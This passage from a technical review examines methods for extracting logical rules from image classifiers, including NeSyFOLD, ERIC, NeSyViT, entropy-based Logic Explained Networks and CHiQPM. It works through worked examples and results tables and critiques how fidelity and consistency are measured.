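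FOLD-SE-M learns from the class labels of the training images, not from the network's predictions, so its rules are a new classifier built on the network's filters. The rules and the network can agree because both are right, even if they reach the answer in different ways.

### How filters get their names

The raw rules refer to filters by number, as in "class 2 if not 3 and 54 and not ab1". To replace the numbers with words, Padalkar and colleagues use segmentation masks, which are images in which people have labelled every pixel with the object it belongs to. The procedure is:

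1. Find the ten images with the highest norm for the filter.
2. Enlarge the feature map to the size of the image and use it to mask out everything except the region where the filter responds.
3. For each labelled object, calculate what share of that region it occupies.
4. Add up the shares over the ten images and rescale them to sum to 1.
5. Name the filter after the top-scoring object and any others within a chosen margin of it.

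A filter that scores 0.5 for cabinets, 0.4 for doors and 0.1 for drawers gets the name "cabinets1 door1" when the margin is 0.1. The digits distinguish it from other filters with the same name.

The paper calls the score in step 3 "intersection over union", but its formula divides by the area of the region alone, which favours large objects. If a filter responds to taps but its coarse map also covers the surrounding wall, the wall will fill more of the region and the filter may be named "wall".

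The researchers checked the names by hand on test images that the rules classified correctly. They counted a name as fitting if at least one of its objects was adequately visible in the highlighted region. Wider margins raised the share of fitting names, but they also made the names longer, and a name that lists four objects meets this criterion more easily than a name that lists one.

Named predicates would also let people write rules for classes that the network never learned. Padalkar and colleagues give "beach if sand and water" as an example but leave the idea for future work.

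### ERIC and the 2024 results

NeSyFOLD's main point of comparison is ERIC, which Ngan, Garcez and Townsend (2022) describe in *Extracting Meaningful High-Fidelity Knowledge from Convolutional Neural Networks*. ERIC measures a filter's activity by summing the absolute values in its feature map, and uses the mean of this sum over the training set as the threshold. It then trains a decision tree to predict the network's outputs from the resulting true-or-false values, and each path through the tree becomes a conjunction. Unlike FOLD-SE-M, this training directly targets fidelity to the network.

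Ngan and colleagues tested ERIC on a network that classified photographs of faces as male or female, and limited each rule to three predicates. The network was right on 93.0% of images and the rules on 87.3%, with a fidelity of 91.1%. Because there are only two answers, these figures imply that the network alone was right on about 7.3% of images and the rules alone on about 1.6%.

One of the rules was "NOT QE AND NOT DD AND LC, so female". The letters are arbitrary labels for filters. To find their meaning, the researchers averaged each filter's feature maps over ten images with high activity and looked at which part of the face stood out. This works only if the same part of the face is in roughly the same place in every picture. They used the same approach on chest x-rays, where the rules can reveal features that help the network but have no medical justification. Their own data carried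 this risk because the COVID-19 images and the healthy ones came from different collections.

Padalkar and colleagues compared NeSyFOLD with ERIC on subsets of Places, a collection of photographs of indoor and outdoor scenes, and on 43 types of German traffic sign. They also tested a variant in which they first retrained the network with Elite BackProp, a method that ties each class to a few strongly responding filters. In the table, each cell gives accuracy, fidelity and the total number of predicates in the rules:

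| Classes | Network's accuracy | ERIC | NeSyFOLD | NeSyFOLD with Elite BackProp |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 rooms | 97% | 89%, 89%, 52 | 92%, 93%, 28 | 92%, 93%, 12 |
| 3 rooms | 94% | 81%, 82%, 118 | 84%, 85%, 49 | 86%, 87%, 16 |
| 5 rooms | 85% | 63%, 65%, 171 | 64%, 67%, 131 | 67%, 70%, 30 |
| 10 rooms | 70% | 36%, 39%, 208 | 42%, 46%, 131 | 44%, 49%, 65 |
| 43 traffic signs | 98% | 73%, 73%, 626 | 75%, 75%, 418 | 85%, 85%, 99 |

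The clearest gain from Elite BackProp is shorter rules. It cut the number of predicates by at least half on every dataset, while accuracy and fidelity stayed about the same or improved.

NeSyFOLD's advantage over ERIC in fidelity is smaller than the gap between the paper's averages. The paper reports 70% for ERIC and 78% for plain NeSyFOLD, but ERIC's average leaves out two road-scene datasets that had no fidelity figure available for it, and NeSyFOLD did well on both. Over the five datasets in the table, NeSyFOLD's average is 73%. ERIC's code is proprietary, so its figures come from earlier papers and not from the same trained networks.

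All three methods get worse as the number of classes grows. With ten room classes, even the best rules disagree with the network on about half of the images. Padalkar and colleagues attribute this to the information lost in converting more filters to true-or-false values. The filters were probably poor to begin with, since the network was only 70% accurate. For this dataset, the researchers built the rules from only the 10% of images in each class on which the network was most confident.

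### Training the filters to be nearly true or false

If rounding the activations is what loses accuracy, one remedy is to train a network whose activations are already close to 0 or 1. Padalkar, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Improving Interpretability and Accuracy in Neuro-Symbolic Rule Extraction Using Class-Specific Sparse Filters*, do this by adding a second term to the training loss. They assign K filters to each class, with K = 5 for most datasets and K = 20 for the ten rooms and the traffic signs. For every training image, the target is 1 for the filters assigned to its class and 0 for all the others. The filter's actual value is

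1 / (1 + e^−(norm − threshold))

which lies between 0 and 1 and equals 0.5 when the norm is exactly at the threshold. The added term penalises the distance between these values and their targets. After training, the method rounds the values and passes them to FOLD-SE-M.

The researchers tried five ways of doing this. The figures are averages over seven datasets, the five above and the two road-scene ones:

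| Training | Network's accuracy | Accuracy of rules | Fidelity | Predicates in rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Elite BackProp (the 2024 method) | 90% | 78% | 80% | 36 |
| New term added halfway through training | 90% | 77% | 79% | 30 |
| New term from the start, filters assigned by activity | 89% | 86% | 87% | 24 |
| New term from the start, filters assigned at random | 90% | 87% | 87% | 17 |
| New term only, filters assigned at random | 26% | 79% | 24% | 14 |
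| As in the fourth row, but without thresholds | 81% | 61% | 60% | 12 |

With random assignment from the start, the rules came within 3 points of the network's average accuracy, and the network lost no accuracy. On the ten rooms, the accuracy of the rules rose from 44% to 61%, which supports the view that rounding caused most of the earlier loss. But when the researchers trained the network in the ordinary way first and chose the filters afterwards, the rules were no more accurate than before, so the method is of little use for explaining an existing network.

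Random assignment worked best, even though the filters had no connection to their assigned classes before training created one. A filter assigned to "bathroom" has a target of 1 on every bathroom, whether or not a toilet is in view, so the loss trains it to detect the class rather than an object. The filters at the top of the rules still responded to plausible objects, such as toilets and sinks for bathrooms and beds for bedrooms.

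The fifth row shows that rules can be accurate without being faithful to their network. The researchers left out the standard classification loss, so the network's final layers never learned the task, and its accuracy on two rooms was 50%, the same as guessing. The rules for those rooms were right on 94% of images. Their accuracy could only have come from the true labels, and they explain nothing about the network's predictions.

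In the last row, no threshold is subtracted. Norms are never negative, so every value is at least 0.5 and inactive filters can't get close to 0. As a result, the accuracy of the rules on the ten rooms fell to 8%.

### Extension to vision transformers

Vision transformers have no convolutional filters to turn into predicates. In NeSyViT, Padalkar and Gupta (2025), in *Symbolic Rule Extraction From Attention-Guided Sparse Representations in Vision Transformers*, replace the last layer of a ViT with a new layer of 128 neurons, whose outputs lie between 0 and 1. They retrain the model with a loss that has three parts:

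- A contrastive term pulls the outputs for images of the same class together and pushes those of different classes apart.
- An entropy term pushes every output towards 0 or 1.
- A sparsity term keeps most outputs near 0.

Each neuron then becomes a predicate with a fixed threshold of 0.5, and FOLD-SE-M learns the rules as before. The threshold is no longer computed from activation statistics, because training has adjusted the activations to fit it.

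| Classes | Ordinary ViT | NeSyViT | Predicates in rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 rooms | 99% | 100% | 2 |
| 3 rooms | 98% | 99% | 3 |
| Desert road, forest road, street | 97% | 99% | 3 |
| Desert road, driveway, highway | 91% | 98% | 5 |
| 5 rooms | 90% | 98% | 5 |
| 10 rooms | 76% | 94% | 14 |
| 43 traffic signs | 99% | 98% | 51 |

NeSyViT was more accurate than the ordinary ViT on six of the seven datasets, and its accuracy over all seven averaged about 5 points higher. NeSyFOLD with Elite BackProp averaged 10 points less than its network, and its rules were three times as long.

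The two models differ in their training loss as well as their last step, so the gain doesn't show that rules classify better than class weights. The contrastive term alone might explain the gain. Training an ordinary linear layer on the same 128 outputs would separate the two effects. The test is worthwhile because the gain is large, at 18 points on the ten rooms, and both models start with the same pretrained weights.

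Padalkar and Gupta do not report fidelity. In NeSyViT, the rules make the final decision, so there is no other output layer to compare them with. The rules describe that decision exactly, but they do not explain the ordinary ViT.

The rules are also so short that they explain little. For 43 traffic signs, the 43 rules use an average of 44 distinct predicates in total, or about one neuron per sign. A rule such as "neuron 12, so stop sign" is readable, but the neuron already detects the sign, and the rule doesn't show how the layers below make that possible. The same is true to a lesser degree of the retrained convolutional networks, whose best rules for the traffic signs contain 43 predicates.

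The complete list for bedrooms, bathrooms and kitchens is:

1. bedroom if bed1
2. bathroom if not water_cooler1_tray1_refrigerator1_range1
3. kitchen if refrigerator2

The second rule works because the first has already classified the bedrooms, so among these three classes an image without kitchen features must show a bathroom. On its own, the second rule would classify an image of a forest as a bathroom. The third rule applies only if there is no bed and both the neuron with the four-part name and "refrigerator2" are active. If the first two conditions hold but "refrigerator2" is inactive, no rule applies and the image gets no class.

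The neurons' names are less reliable than the logic of the rules. The researchers named neurons with NeSyFOLD's procedure, using heatmaps from the transformer's attention instead of feature maps. The neuron called "bed1" responded consistently to beds, but the other two responded to mixtures of things. Sawant and Krejčí (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks*, attribute mixed neurons in general to superposition, in which a layer represents more features than it has neurons. In NeSyViT, the training loss may be a more direct cause, because it rewards neurons for separating the classes and for being nearly true or false, but not for representing a single object.

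## Entropy-based networks: rules from a truth table of concepts

NeSyViT's rules describe its decisions exactly, but people have to work out afterwards what its neurons stand for. A concept bottleneck model avoids this because its features have names from the start. *Entropy-based Logic Explanations of Neural Networks* (Barbiero, Ciravegna and colleagues, 2021) presents a network that takes named concepts as input, predicts a class and yields a short rule for each class. It has hidden layers between the concepts and the class, so it can learn patterns that a single weighted sum can't express, such as the arctic fox having white or brown fur but not both.

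### Making the concepts compete

Each class has its own first layer, the entropy layer. For a given class, the relevance of concept j is the sum of the absolute weights leaving it:

γ_j = |W_j1| + |W_j2| + … + |W_jn|

where n is the number of neurons in the layer. A softmax turns the relevances of all k concepts into shares that add up to 1:

α_j = e^(γ_j/τ) / (e^(γ_1/τ) + … + e^(γ_k/τ))

One concept's share can therefore grow only if the combined share of the others shrinks. At a low temperature τ, the most relevant concept gets almost the entire total, and at a high one the shares are nearly equal. The layer divides each share by the largest share to get a score, so the top concept scores 1. It then multiplies each concept's value by its score before applying the weights.

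Training minimises

classification loss + λ × (sum of H over all classes), with H = −(α_1·log α_1 + … + α_k·log α_k)

H is the entropy of the shares. It is zero when one concept has the whole share and highest when all the shares are equal, so the penalty favours using only a few concepts per class.

Barbiero and colleagues compared this penalty with the more common L1 penalty, the sum of absolute weights, on a toy problem with four concepts. L1 left a score of about 0.99 on a concept that the answer didn't need, while the entropy penalty removed that concept. On real data, the strength of the penalty, λ, mattered less than one might expect. In a test on records of political regimes with τ at 5, rules averaged 2.5, 1.6, 3.25 and 2.0 predicates as λ rose in steps from 10^−6 to 10^−3.

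Because γ uses absolute weights, it measures how strongly a concept is connected but not whether it counts for or against the class. In the KT algorithm, the sign of a weight shows whether a NOT is needed. In an entropy-based network, a concept may excite some hidden neurons and inhibit others, so the NOTs have to be determined from the network's observed outputs.

### Building and simplifying the table

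The method keeps a concept in the rule if its score is at least 0.5. A score equals e^((γ_j − largest γ)/τ), so this amounts to keeping every concept whose relevance is within about 0.69·τ of the largest. Take an arctic-fox class with four concepts and τ = 0.7, the value that the researchers used for their hospital and bird data:

| Concept | Relevance γ | Share α | Score | In the rule? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
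| White fur | 3.0 | 0.34 | 1.00 | yes |
| Brown fur | 2.9 | 0.29 | 0.87 | yes |
| Pointed ears | 2.7 | 0.22 | 0.65 | yes |
| Snow | 2.4 | 0.14 | 0.42 | no |

Next, the method runs a set of images through the network. It rounds each remaining concept to true or false at 0.5, does the same with the network's output for the class, and records the results. Suppose 100 images give this table:

| White fur | Brown fur | Pointed ears | Images | Network's answer |
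|---|---|---|---|---|
| true | false | true | 40 | arctic fox |
| false | true | true | 25 | arctic fox |
| true | false | false | 5 | arctic fox |
| false | false | true | 20 | other |
| true | true | true | 6 | other |
| false | false | false | 4 | other |

Barbiero and colleagues call this an empirical truth table, because it contains only the patterns that occur in the data. As in NeuroLogic, each positive row becomes a clause:

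(white AND NOT brown AND ears) OR (NOT white AND brown AND ears) OR (white AND NOT brown AND NOT ears)

The first and third clauses differ only in the ears, so the rule simplifies to

(white AND NOT brown) OR (NOT white AND brown AND ears)

White fur appears both with and without a NOT. A simplified rule for a single weighted sum never needs that.

The method ranks the positive rows by how many images match each one, then adds them to the rule in that order as long as the rule's accuracy on validation data improves. Measuring accuracy requires the true labels, and PyTorch Explain's *Logic explanations for entropy-based LENs*, the documentation for the researchers' software, lists them among the inputs to the extraction step.

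Selecting rows by accuracy can hide the network's mistakes. Suppose the five white animals without pointed ears are polar bears that the network takes for foxes. If the validation images include similar bears, adding the third row makes the rule less accurate, so the method leaves it out. The shorter rule is better at recognising foxes, but someone reading it to understand the network will not learn about this mistake.

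### Dropped concepts, collisions and missing patterns

Even a complete table can misdescribe the network, for three reasons.

Snow is absent from the rule but not from the network. Its value still enters the entropy layer at 42% strength, and after this scaling its absolute weights add up to about 1.0, a third of the total for white fur. Two white animals with pointed ears can therefore get different answers because only one of them is standing in snow. The bird experiments used 108 concepts and the rules contain fewer than four predicates on average, which leaves about a hundred concepts per class that could have some influence of this kind. (The entropy penalty keeps the influence small but doesn't remove it.)

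Rounding can also give different inputs the same truth values. In the paper's example, concept values of (0.1, 0.7) and (0.2, 0.9) both become (false, true). This is harmless if the network assigns both inputs to the same class. But if ten images share a pattern of truth values and the network classifies six of them as "arctic fox", any rule built on these predicates must differ from the network on at least four. Barbiero and colleagues suggest splitting a concept into finer ones, which makes the rules longer.

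The fox table also contains only six of the eight possible combinations of its three concepts, because the other two never occur. The rule rejects a brown animal without pointed ears only because the table has no row for it. One could feed that pattern to the network directly, since its inputs are concepts, but the output might depend on the value chosen for snow.

The problem grows quickly, because ten concepts already have 1,024 combinations. In one of the experiments, the network decides whether a handwritten digit is even from ten concepts, one per digit. Its rule for "even" has five clauses, each with one even digit true and the other nine digits false. Ciravegna and colleagues obtained a much shorter rule from a related network:

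NOT one AND NOT three AND NOT five AND NOT seven AND NOT nine, so even

The two rules agree whenever exactly one digit is true. If the digit recogniser scores every digit below 0.5, the short rule gives "even" and the long one doesn't. Ordinary digits provide no evidence about which rule better describes either network in that case.

### Results from 2021

The researchers used four datasets. MIMIC-II holds the records of 32,536 intensive-care patients, and the task is to predict who recovers. V-Dem describes political regimes in 202 countries since 1789, and the task is to identify electoral democracies. The other two are the digit task and CUB, the photographs of 200 bird species that Koh and colleagues also used. All figures are averages over five training runs, each tested on data held out from it:

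| | MIMIC-II | V-Dem | Even or odd digit | CUB |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy of entropy network | 79.1% | 94.5% | 99.8% | 93.0% |
| Accuracy of ordinary network | 77.8% | 94.5% | 99.7% | 93.1% |
| Accuracy of rules (average F1 score) | 66.9% | 89.9% | 99.6% | 95.2% |
| Fidelity of rules | 79.1% | 90.9% | 99.6% | 99.9% |
| Predicates per rule | 3.5 | 3.1 | 50 | 3.7 |
| Consistency across runs | 28.75% | 46.25% | 100% | 35.5% |

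The F1 score combines the share of a class that a rule finds with the share of the rule's positive predictions that are correct, so the first and third rows are not directly comparable.

The network itself loses almost no accuracy by having to choose a few concepts, and its rules are very short. On MIMIC-II, decision trees produced slightly more accurate rules (69.2%), but with 67 predicates instead of 3.5. Bayesian Rule Lists, a method that selects rules by statistical inference, produced slightly more accurate rules than the entropy network on all four datasets, but on CUB it took about three days of computing, compared with three minutes for the entropy network.

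The fidelity on MIMIC-II is low for a method that the paper recommends for "safe deployment", since the rules disagree with the network on about one patient in five. The published rules from one run suggest a further problem:

- NOT liver disease AND NOT stroke AND NOT cancer, so recovers
- cancer OR (high age AND NOT normal intravenous fluids on day one), so does not recover

A younger stroke patient without cancer satisfies neither rule, while an old patient with abnormal fluids and none of the three diseases satisfies both. Each class has its own entropy layer and table, and the method doesn't require the rules for opposite outcomes to complement each other.

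CUB is an easier test of rule extraction than you might expect from its 200 classes. The original labels for attributes such as wing colour and beak shape were noisy, so the researchers marked an attribute as present for a whole species if at least half of its photographs showed it. Every photograph of a species therefore has the same pattern of 108 concepts, and a rule only has to separate that pattern from 199 others. "Medium size AND buff legs" is enough to identify the rhinoceros auklet, although it leaves out most of the bird's appearance.

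#### What 99.9% fidelity means with 200 classes

Barbiero and colleagues do not explain how they averaged fidelity over the bird species. PyTorch Explain's *Logic explanation metrics* page describes a function that tests a formula against one target class at a time, which suggests a separate comparison for each species. Zhang and Yu (2024), who retrained the entropy network as a baseline in *LR-XFL*, explicitly define fidelity this way. For each class, they count the images on which the rule and the network agree about whether the image belongs to that class, then average over the classes.

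Because each photograph shows only one species, rules that never apply would score 99.5% by this measure, just as always answering "no" would score about 90% on ten digits.

The original figure, 99.86% before rounding, is better than that but leaves a lot of room for error. A disagreement rate of 0.14% per species adds up to 0.28 disagreements per photograph. If all of them were misses, the rules would miss the network's answer on 28% of the photographs. If each miss came with a false alarm for another species, the share would be 14%. On a task with two classes, 99.9% would mean much closer agreement between the rules and the network.

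The retrained network had a fidelity of 99.71% on CUB, or 0.58 disagreements per photograph, and 77.24% on MIMIC-II, both close to the original results. The averaging is still somewhat uncertain because Zhang and Yu also report a rule accuracy of 91.71% on CUB. With that fidelity and a network that classifies 82.2% of photographs correctly, their formula would give a rule accuracy above 99.5%, so the reported fidelity, the reported rule accuracy or both must come from a different calculation.

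#### Different rules from each training run

Consistency measures whether the rules from different runs mention the same concepts. It is the average share of runs in which a concept appears, counting only concepts that appear at least once, so the lowest possible value with five runs is 20%. On MIMIC-II, consistency is 28.75%, which means a typical concept appears in the rules of only one or two of the five runs. The 100% on digits is expected because the rules there use all ten concepts.

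Barbiero and colleagues write that their method is a close second to Bayesian Rule Lists in consistency. Averaged over the four datasets, consistency is 53% for their method, 62% for Bayesian Rule Lists, and 51% for the older psi network.

Low consistency makes a rule from one run poor evidence about which symptoms matter in general. The rules may still be faithful to their networks, because each run uses different training data, and when several concepts carry similar information, two equally good networks may rely on different ones.

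Consistency also doesn't account for the logic of the rules, such as whether a concept is negated. Ciravegna and colleagues published two rules for death on MIMIC-II, one from a network trained on the patients' outcomes and one from a network trained to copy another classifier. Both mention stroke and atrial fibrillation (an irregular heartbeat), but the first requires that the patient not have atrial fibrillation and the second requires that the patient have it. Consistency would still count atrial fibrillation as a match.

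### Logic Explained Networks

Ciravegna and colleagues, who include most of the same researchers, placed this approach in a wider family called Logic Explained Networks (LENs). Every LEN takes named concepts as input and builds its rules from an empirical truth table. The three designs they tested limit the concepts in a rule in different ways.

The psi network came first, in 2020, and the LogicCBM paper later compared its design with it. Each neuron in a psi network has only a few incoming connections, usually between two and nine. The method writes a rule for every neuron, including hidden ones, and substitutes the rules into one another, much as KT does.

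Halfway through training, the mu network removes every concept whose outgoing weights have a norm (the square root of the sum of their squares) below half the largest such norm, and then training continues. A removed concept can no longer affect the answer, which eliminates the snow problem.

The ReLU network is not pruned. For a single input, some hidden neurons are active and the others output zero. With the active neurons fixed, the network computes one weighted sum of the concepts before its final output function. Multiplying the layers' weight matrices, with the inactive neurons left out, gives the weights in that sum. The method keeps the concepts with the largest weights for that input. This comes closest to reading a rule from class weights, but the weights change whenever a different set of neurons is active.

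Both papers report the same fidelity for the psi network, so their tests are probably comparable. Each cell gives fidelity, with the number of predicates in brackets:

| Network | MIMIC-II | V-Dem | Even or odd digit | CUB |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| psi | 51.6% (20.6) | 69.7% (5.4) | 65.7% (96.9) | 77.3% (16.0) |
| mu | 88.4% (15.8) | 94.7% (9.1) | 99.8% (80.5) | 95.2% (14.7) |
| ReLU | 75.6% (39.5) | 96.4% (18.4) | 99.9% (73.3) | 89.3% (60.6) |
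| Entropy | 79.1% (3.5) | 90.9% (3.1) | 99.6% (50) | 99.9% (3.7) |

The mu network has higher fidelity than the entropy network on three of the four datasets, but its rules are longer. Its rules on MIMIC-II were also more consistent, at 71% compared with 29%. Removing the dropped concepts from the network may explain part of these improvements, though longer rules alone could raise fidelity. The CUB column is the hardest to interpret. If 95.2% were an average of one-against-rest comparisons, the mu network's rules would do worse than rules that never apply, which seems unlikely given their reported accuracy of 93.7%.

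Ciravegna and colleagues attribute the psi network's poor explanations to its limited capacity to learn. That can't be the whole reason, because the network classified 99.8% of the digits correctly, while its rules classified only 65.6% correctly. Rounding every hidden neuron to true or false is a more likely cause, since the errors can build up as the rules are combined.

A LEN can also explain a separate classifier by training on that classifier's predictions instead of the true labels. This would make the approach useful for networks already in use, but the published test gives little evidence of how well it works. For the mu network on MIMIC-II, the rules' accuracy, length, fidelity and consistency, including the standard deviations, are the same to two decimal places as in the ordinary task. Two different training targets are very unlikely to produce identical figures, so the table probably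 repeats one set of results.

### Later work

Researchers have since applied LENs in several fields. *Digital Histopathology with Graph Neural Networks* (2023) used one to explain a network that classifies tissue images. The concepts are clusters of the network's own activations, so someone still has to work out what each cluster shows. *Explainable Malware Detection with Tailored Logic Explained Networks* (2024) adapted the method to detect malware and built each class rule from only the most useful local rules.

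Zhang and Yu questioned joining rules with OR. They worked on federated learning, in which several organisations train one model without sharing their data. Each organisation extracts rules locally, and a server combines them. If the rules are "beak, so bird" and "wings, so bird", OR produces a rule that classifies anything with wings as a bird. Their system joins rules with AND if the concepts tend to occur together in the local rules, and with OR if the concepts exclude one another, as digits do.

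On CUB, the system chose AND. Forcing it to use OR instead reduced rule accuracy from 90.7% to 76.3% and fidelity from 99.64% to 98.83%, below the 99.5% that rules would score if they never applied. If the stated formula holds, a fidelity of 98.83% means 2.3 disagreements per photograph. At most one of these can be a miss, so the rules wrongly accepted at least 1.3 species per photograph on average.

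Combining rules with OR can't cause such errors if each rule is truly sufficient for its class. The rules came from organisations that had each seen a tenth of the data, and they evidently matched patterns those organisations had never encountered. Combining rules with AND is stricter and so removes many false alarms, but it doesn't make the individual rules correct.

Two papers from 2026 deal with unseen patterns in opposite ways, although neither is a test of LENs. *How to Turn an Attention Neural Network into an Interpretable Hard-Logic Predicate* (2026) fits truth tables to the layers of an attention network, the type behind language models. It merges predicates that always switch on and off together in the data, and treats every unseen row as a "don't care", which the simplification may set to true or false. In the fox table, this would allow the shorter rule

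(white AND NOT brown) OR (NOT white AND brown)

The new rule fits the 100 images equally well, but it also accepts brown animals without pointed ears, which the original rule rejects.

*Neuron Activation-based Computation of Logical Explanations for Deep Neural Networks* (2026) is much stricter. It requires a guarantee, like that of an abductive explanation, that holds for every input satisfying the formula. For the clause "white AND NOT brown", this means proving that the network outputs "arctic fox" for every amount of snow, with or without pointed ears, and for every fur value on the correct side of 0.5. A table of observed outputs can refute this claim with a single counterexample but can't prove it.

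## CHiQPM, Concept Rule Learner and LogicCBM: networks trained to contain rules

A truth table of observed outputs covers only the inputs tested. Another approach is to restrict the last layers during training, so that the rule is part of the network's computation and doesn't have to be recovered afterwards. Three systems from 2025 do this with increasing amounts of logic. CHiQPM keeps the sum of features but allows only weights of 0 and 1. Concept Rule Learner places layers of ANDs and ORs before the sum, and LogicCBM uses logic gates that include exclusive OR.

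### Five features per class

An ordinary ResNet-50 has 2,048 weights for every class. *QPM* (Norrenbrock, Kaiser and colleagues, 2025) uses only five features per class, drawn from a shared pool of 50. A weight is 1 if the class uses the feature and 0 if it doesn't, and there are no biases, so a class's score is the sum of its five activations.

The pool is deliberately smaller than the number of classes. With 200 bird species, each feature is used for 20 species on average, so it can't just detect one species, as NeSyViT's neurons tended to do with traffic signs.

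Training has three stages. The researchers first train an ordinary network, with an extra loss term that encourages features to respond to different parts of the image. A solver then picks the 50 features and assigns five to each class. Finally, the researchers fix this matrix of zeros and ones and continue training the rest of the network, so that the features adapt to their classes. The solver maximises

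(correlation of classes with their features) − (similarity among the chosen features) + (bonus for localised features)

The first term uses the correlation between a feature's activation and whether the image belongs to the class, measured over the training images. The second penalises pairs of features that correlate with the same classes, and the third favours features that respond to a small area of the image. The solver must also assign exactly five features to every class, and no two classes can have the same five.

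Suppose the classes fox and wolf may each have two features. Pointed ears correlate at 0.6 with both classes, red fur at 0.5 with fox, and snow at 0.4 with wolf, and the other correlations are negative. The best assignment is ears and red fur for fox, and ears and snow for wolf. The ears feature cancels out when the two scores are subtracted, so the gap between them is the activation of red fur minus that of snow.

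The same cancellation makes the real model easy to read when two classes share four of their five features. On ImageNet, Rottweiler and Doberman differ only in a feature for the head. The model classified one Doberman, photographed with its head out of view, as a Rottweiler. We can predict from the class features that the network will have trouble telling the two breeds apart in such a photograph, but not which breed it will output.

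Pairs of bird species that share all but one feature were rare in QPM, at about 0.13% of all pairs, or roughly 26. *CHiQPM* (Norrenbrock, Kaiser and colleagues, 2025) therefore requires a set number of such pairs. It uses the correlations to find the classes that the ordinary network treats as most alike, and makes pairs of them share all but one feature. At the usual setting, this gives at least 100 pairs among the 200 species.

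CHiQPM also changes the features. It subtracts an average measured on the training images from each activation, divides by the standard deviation, and sets negative results to zero. Each feature therefore has a built-in cut-off, much like ERIC's threshold at the mean, but values above the cut-off still vary in size.

A further loss term deals with a side effect of sharing features between classes. When two classes differ in one feature, the ordinary classification loss acts almost entirely on that feature. In the paper's toy example, the gradient for the differing feature was about 4,000 times that for the shared features. This can make a feature for a red eye also respond to other parts of the bird. The new term raises all of a class's features relative to the features that class doesn't use. On the bird photographs, it cut the share of features with non-zero activations from 39.9% to 22.3%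 (about 11 of the 50) without changing accuracy.

### Accuracy and what the features show

All the models in this table use ResNet-50. The second row, glm-saga, fits a sparse last layer to the ordinary network's existing features, with an average of five per class:

| Model | Features in use | Birds (CUB) | Cars | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary network | 2,048 | 86.6% | 92.1% | 76.1% |
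| glm-saga | 807–1,627 | 78.0% | 86.8% | 58.0% |
| QPM | 50 | 85.1% | 91.8% | 74.2% |
| CHiQPM | 50 | 85.3% | 91.9% | 75.3% |

CHiQPM loses 0.8 points of accuracy on ImageNet, while glm-saga loses 18. Five features are therefore enough for nearly full accuracy, but only if the features can change to suit the assignment. As with the class-specific filters of Padalkar and colleagues, the short description explains a newly trained network, not the original one. Producing a CHiQPM took about 7.6 hours of computing for the birds and 116 for ImageNet.

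*DINO-QPM* (Zimmermann, Norrenbrock and Rosenhahn, 2026) left DINOv2, a large general-purpose image network, unchanged and trained a small network between its outputs and the five-feature layer. The model reached 88.3% accuracy on birds and 94.0% on cars, compared with 87.9% and 91.7% for a linear classifier on DINOv2's summary of the whole image. Reducing the pool to 40 features, with four per class, gave the same accuracy. The comparison somewhat favours the new model because it has a trainable network that the linear classifier lacks, and accuracy depended heavily on how many layers that network had.

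Fidelity doesn't need to be measured in these models, because the model itself calculates the sum of five features. To test whether the features also mean something to people, Norrenbrock and colleagues took the 25 pairs of species that human annotators described most similarly and compared the overlap in the model's class features with the overlap in the human descriptions. The ratio was 75.0% for CHiQPM, 47.9% for QPM and 34.0% for the ordinary network. Two species can share at most four of five features, which caps the ratio at a little over 80%, so 75.0% is close to the maximum. The training didn't use the human descriptions, so this is good evidence that the model groups birds sensibly.

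It is weaker evidence about individual features. People still have to name them by looking at heatmaps, and a feature may respond to several things. This is more likely on ImageNet, where each feature serves about 100 classes and some heatmaps highlight the same patch of the image regardless of its content. Norrenbrock and colleagues left tests with human readers for future work.

### A hierarchy for one image

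For each photograph, CHiQPM arranges the classes in a tree. It sorts each class's features from strongest to weakest activation on that photograph. Two classes share the first branch if they have the same strongest feature, the second branch if their two strongest features match in order, and so on. Cutting the tree at level n leaves every class that shares its n strongest features, in the same order, with the predicted class.

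In the paper's main example, each class has three features. The photograph shows a bronzed cowbird whose red eye is pale and hard to see. Two features common to black birds respond clearly, but the red-eye feature barely does. At level 2, the tree contains five species of black bird, including the correct one. This set is more useful than a single confident guess, and the tree also shows which missing feature would have narrowed the set.

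With the standard five features per class, the levels give these results on the bird photographs:

| Features that must match | True species in the set | Average number of species |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 96.5% | 20.2 |
| 2 | 93.8% | 4.4 |
| 3 | 91.6% | 2.1 |
| 4 | 89.5% | 1.5 |
| 5 | 85.3% | 1.0 |

Requiring three matching features instead of five adds 6.3 points of accuracy but makes the predicted set larger by about one species. A fixed order of features for each class worked less well. At level 3, its sets included the true species for only 86.2% of images, probably because a distinctive feature such as the red eye ranked high even when it wasn't visible.

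CHiQPM can also choose the level for each image using conformal prediction, which calculates a cut-off from separate calibration images so that the predicted set of classes contains the true class at a chosen rate. At a rate of 88%, its sets averaged 1.22 species per image, close to the 1.16 of a standard conformal method that ignores the tree. At 95%, they averaged 9.05, compared with 2.41 for the standard method, though the species in CHiQPM's sets resemble one another more.

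### Why the sum is not an AND

The network adds up a class's five features and compares the total with those of other classes. It doesn't check whether all five are present, so they don't form a conjunction such as "black plumage AND glossy neck AND red eye, so bronzed cowbird".

Suppose that bronzed cowbird has those three features, and that shiny cowbird has the same plumage and neck but a dark eye. For the AND rules, let a feature count as true at 0.5 or more:

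| Plumage, neck, red eye, dark eye | Bronzed score | Shiny score | Network | AND rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 1, 1, 0 | 3 | 2 | bronzed | bronzed |
| 1, 1, 0, 0 | 2 | 2 | tie | neither |
| 0, 0, 2, 0 | 2 | 0 | bronzed | neither |
| 1, 1, 0.6, 0.8 | 2.6 | 2.8 | shiny | both |

In the second row, only the shared features respond. Norrenbrock and colleagues note that two such classes then tie, although this seldom happened on their test images, and they break ties by choosing the class listed first. In the third row, one strong feature makes up for two missing ones. In the last row, both conjunctions are true, and only the exact activations separate the two species.

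If the features were exactly 0 or 1, each class's score would be a count, and the network would predict the class with the most features present. This resembles an M-of-N rule in which M depends on the other classes' scores. CHiQPM's features are fairly close to binary. Two bell curves fitted to each feature's activations, one for "off" and one for "on", hardly overlapped. But the "on" values still vary, and those differences affect the scores.

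### Layers made of ANDs and ORs

Concept Rule Learner, the system in *Learning Concept-Driven Logical Rules for Interpretable and Generalizable Medical Image Classification*, contains real conjunctions. An image network predicts named concepts, and the system rounds each prediction to true or false. The concepts then pass through two logical layers, each with 256 AND and OR nodes whose connections define the rules. A final linear layer has a weight for each rule and class, and for each class it adds up the weights of the rules that are true.

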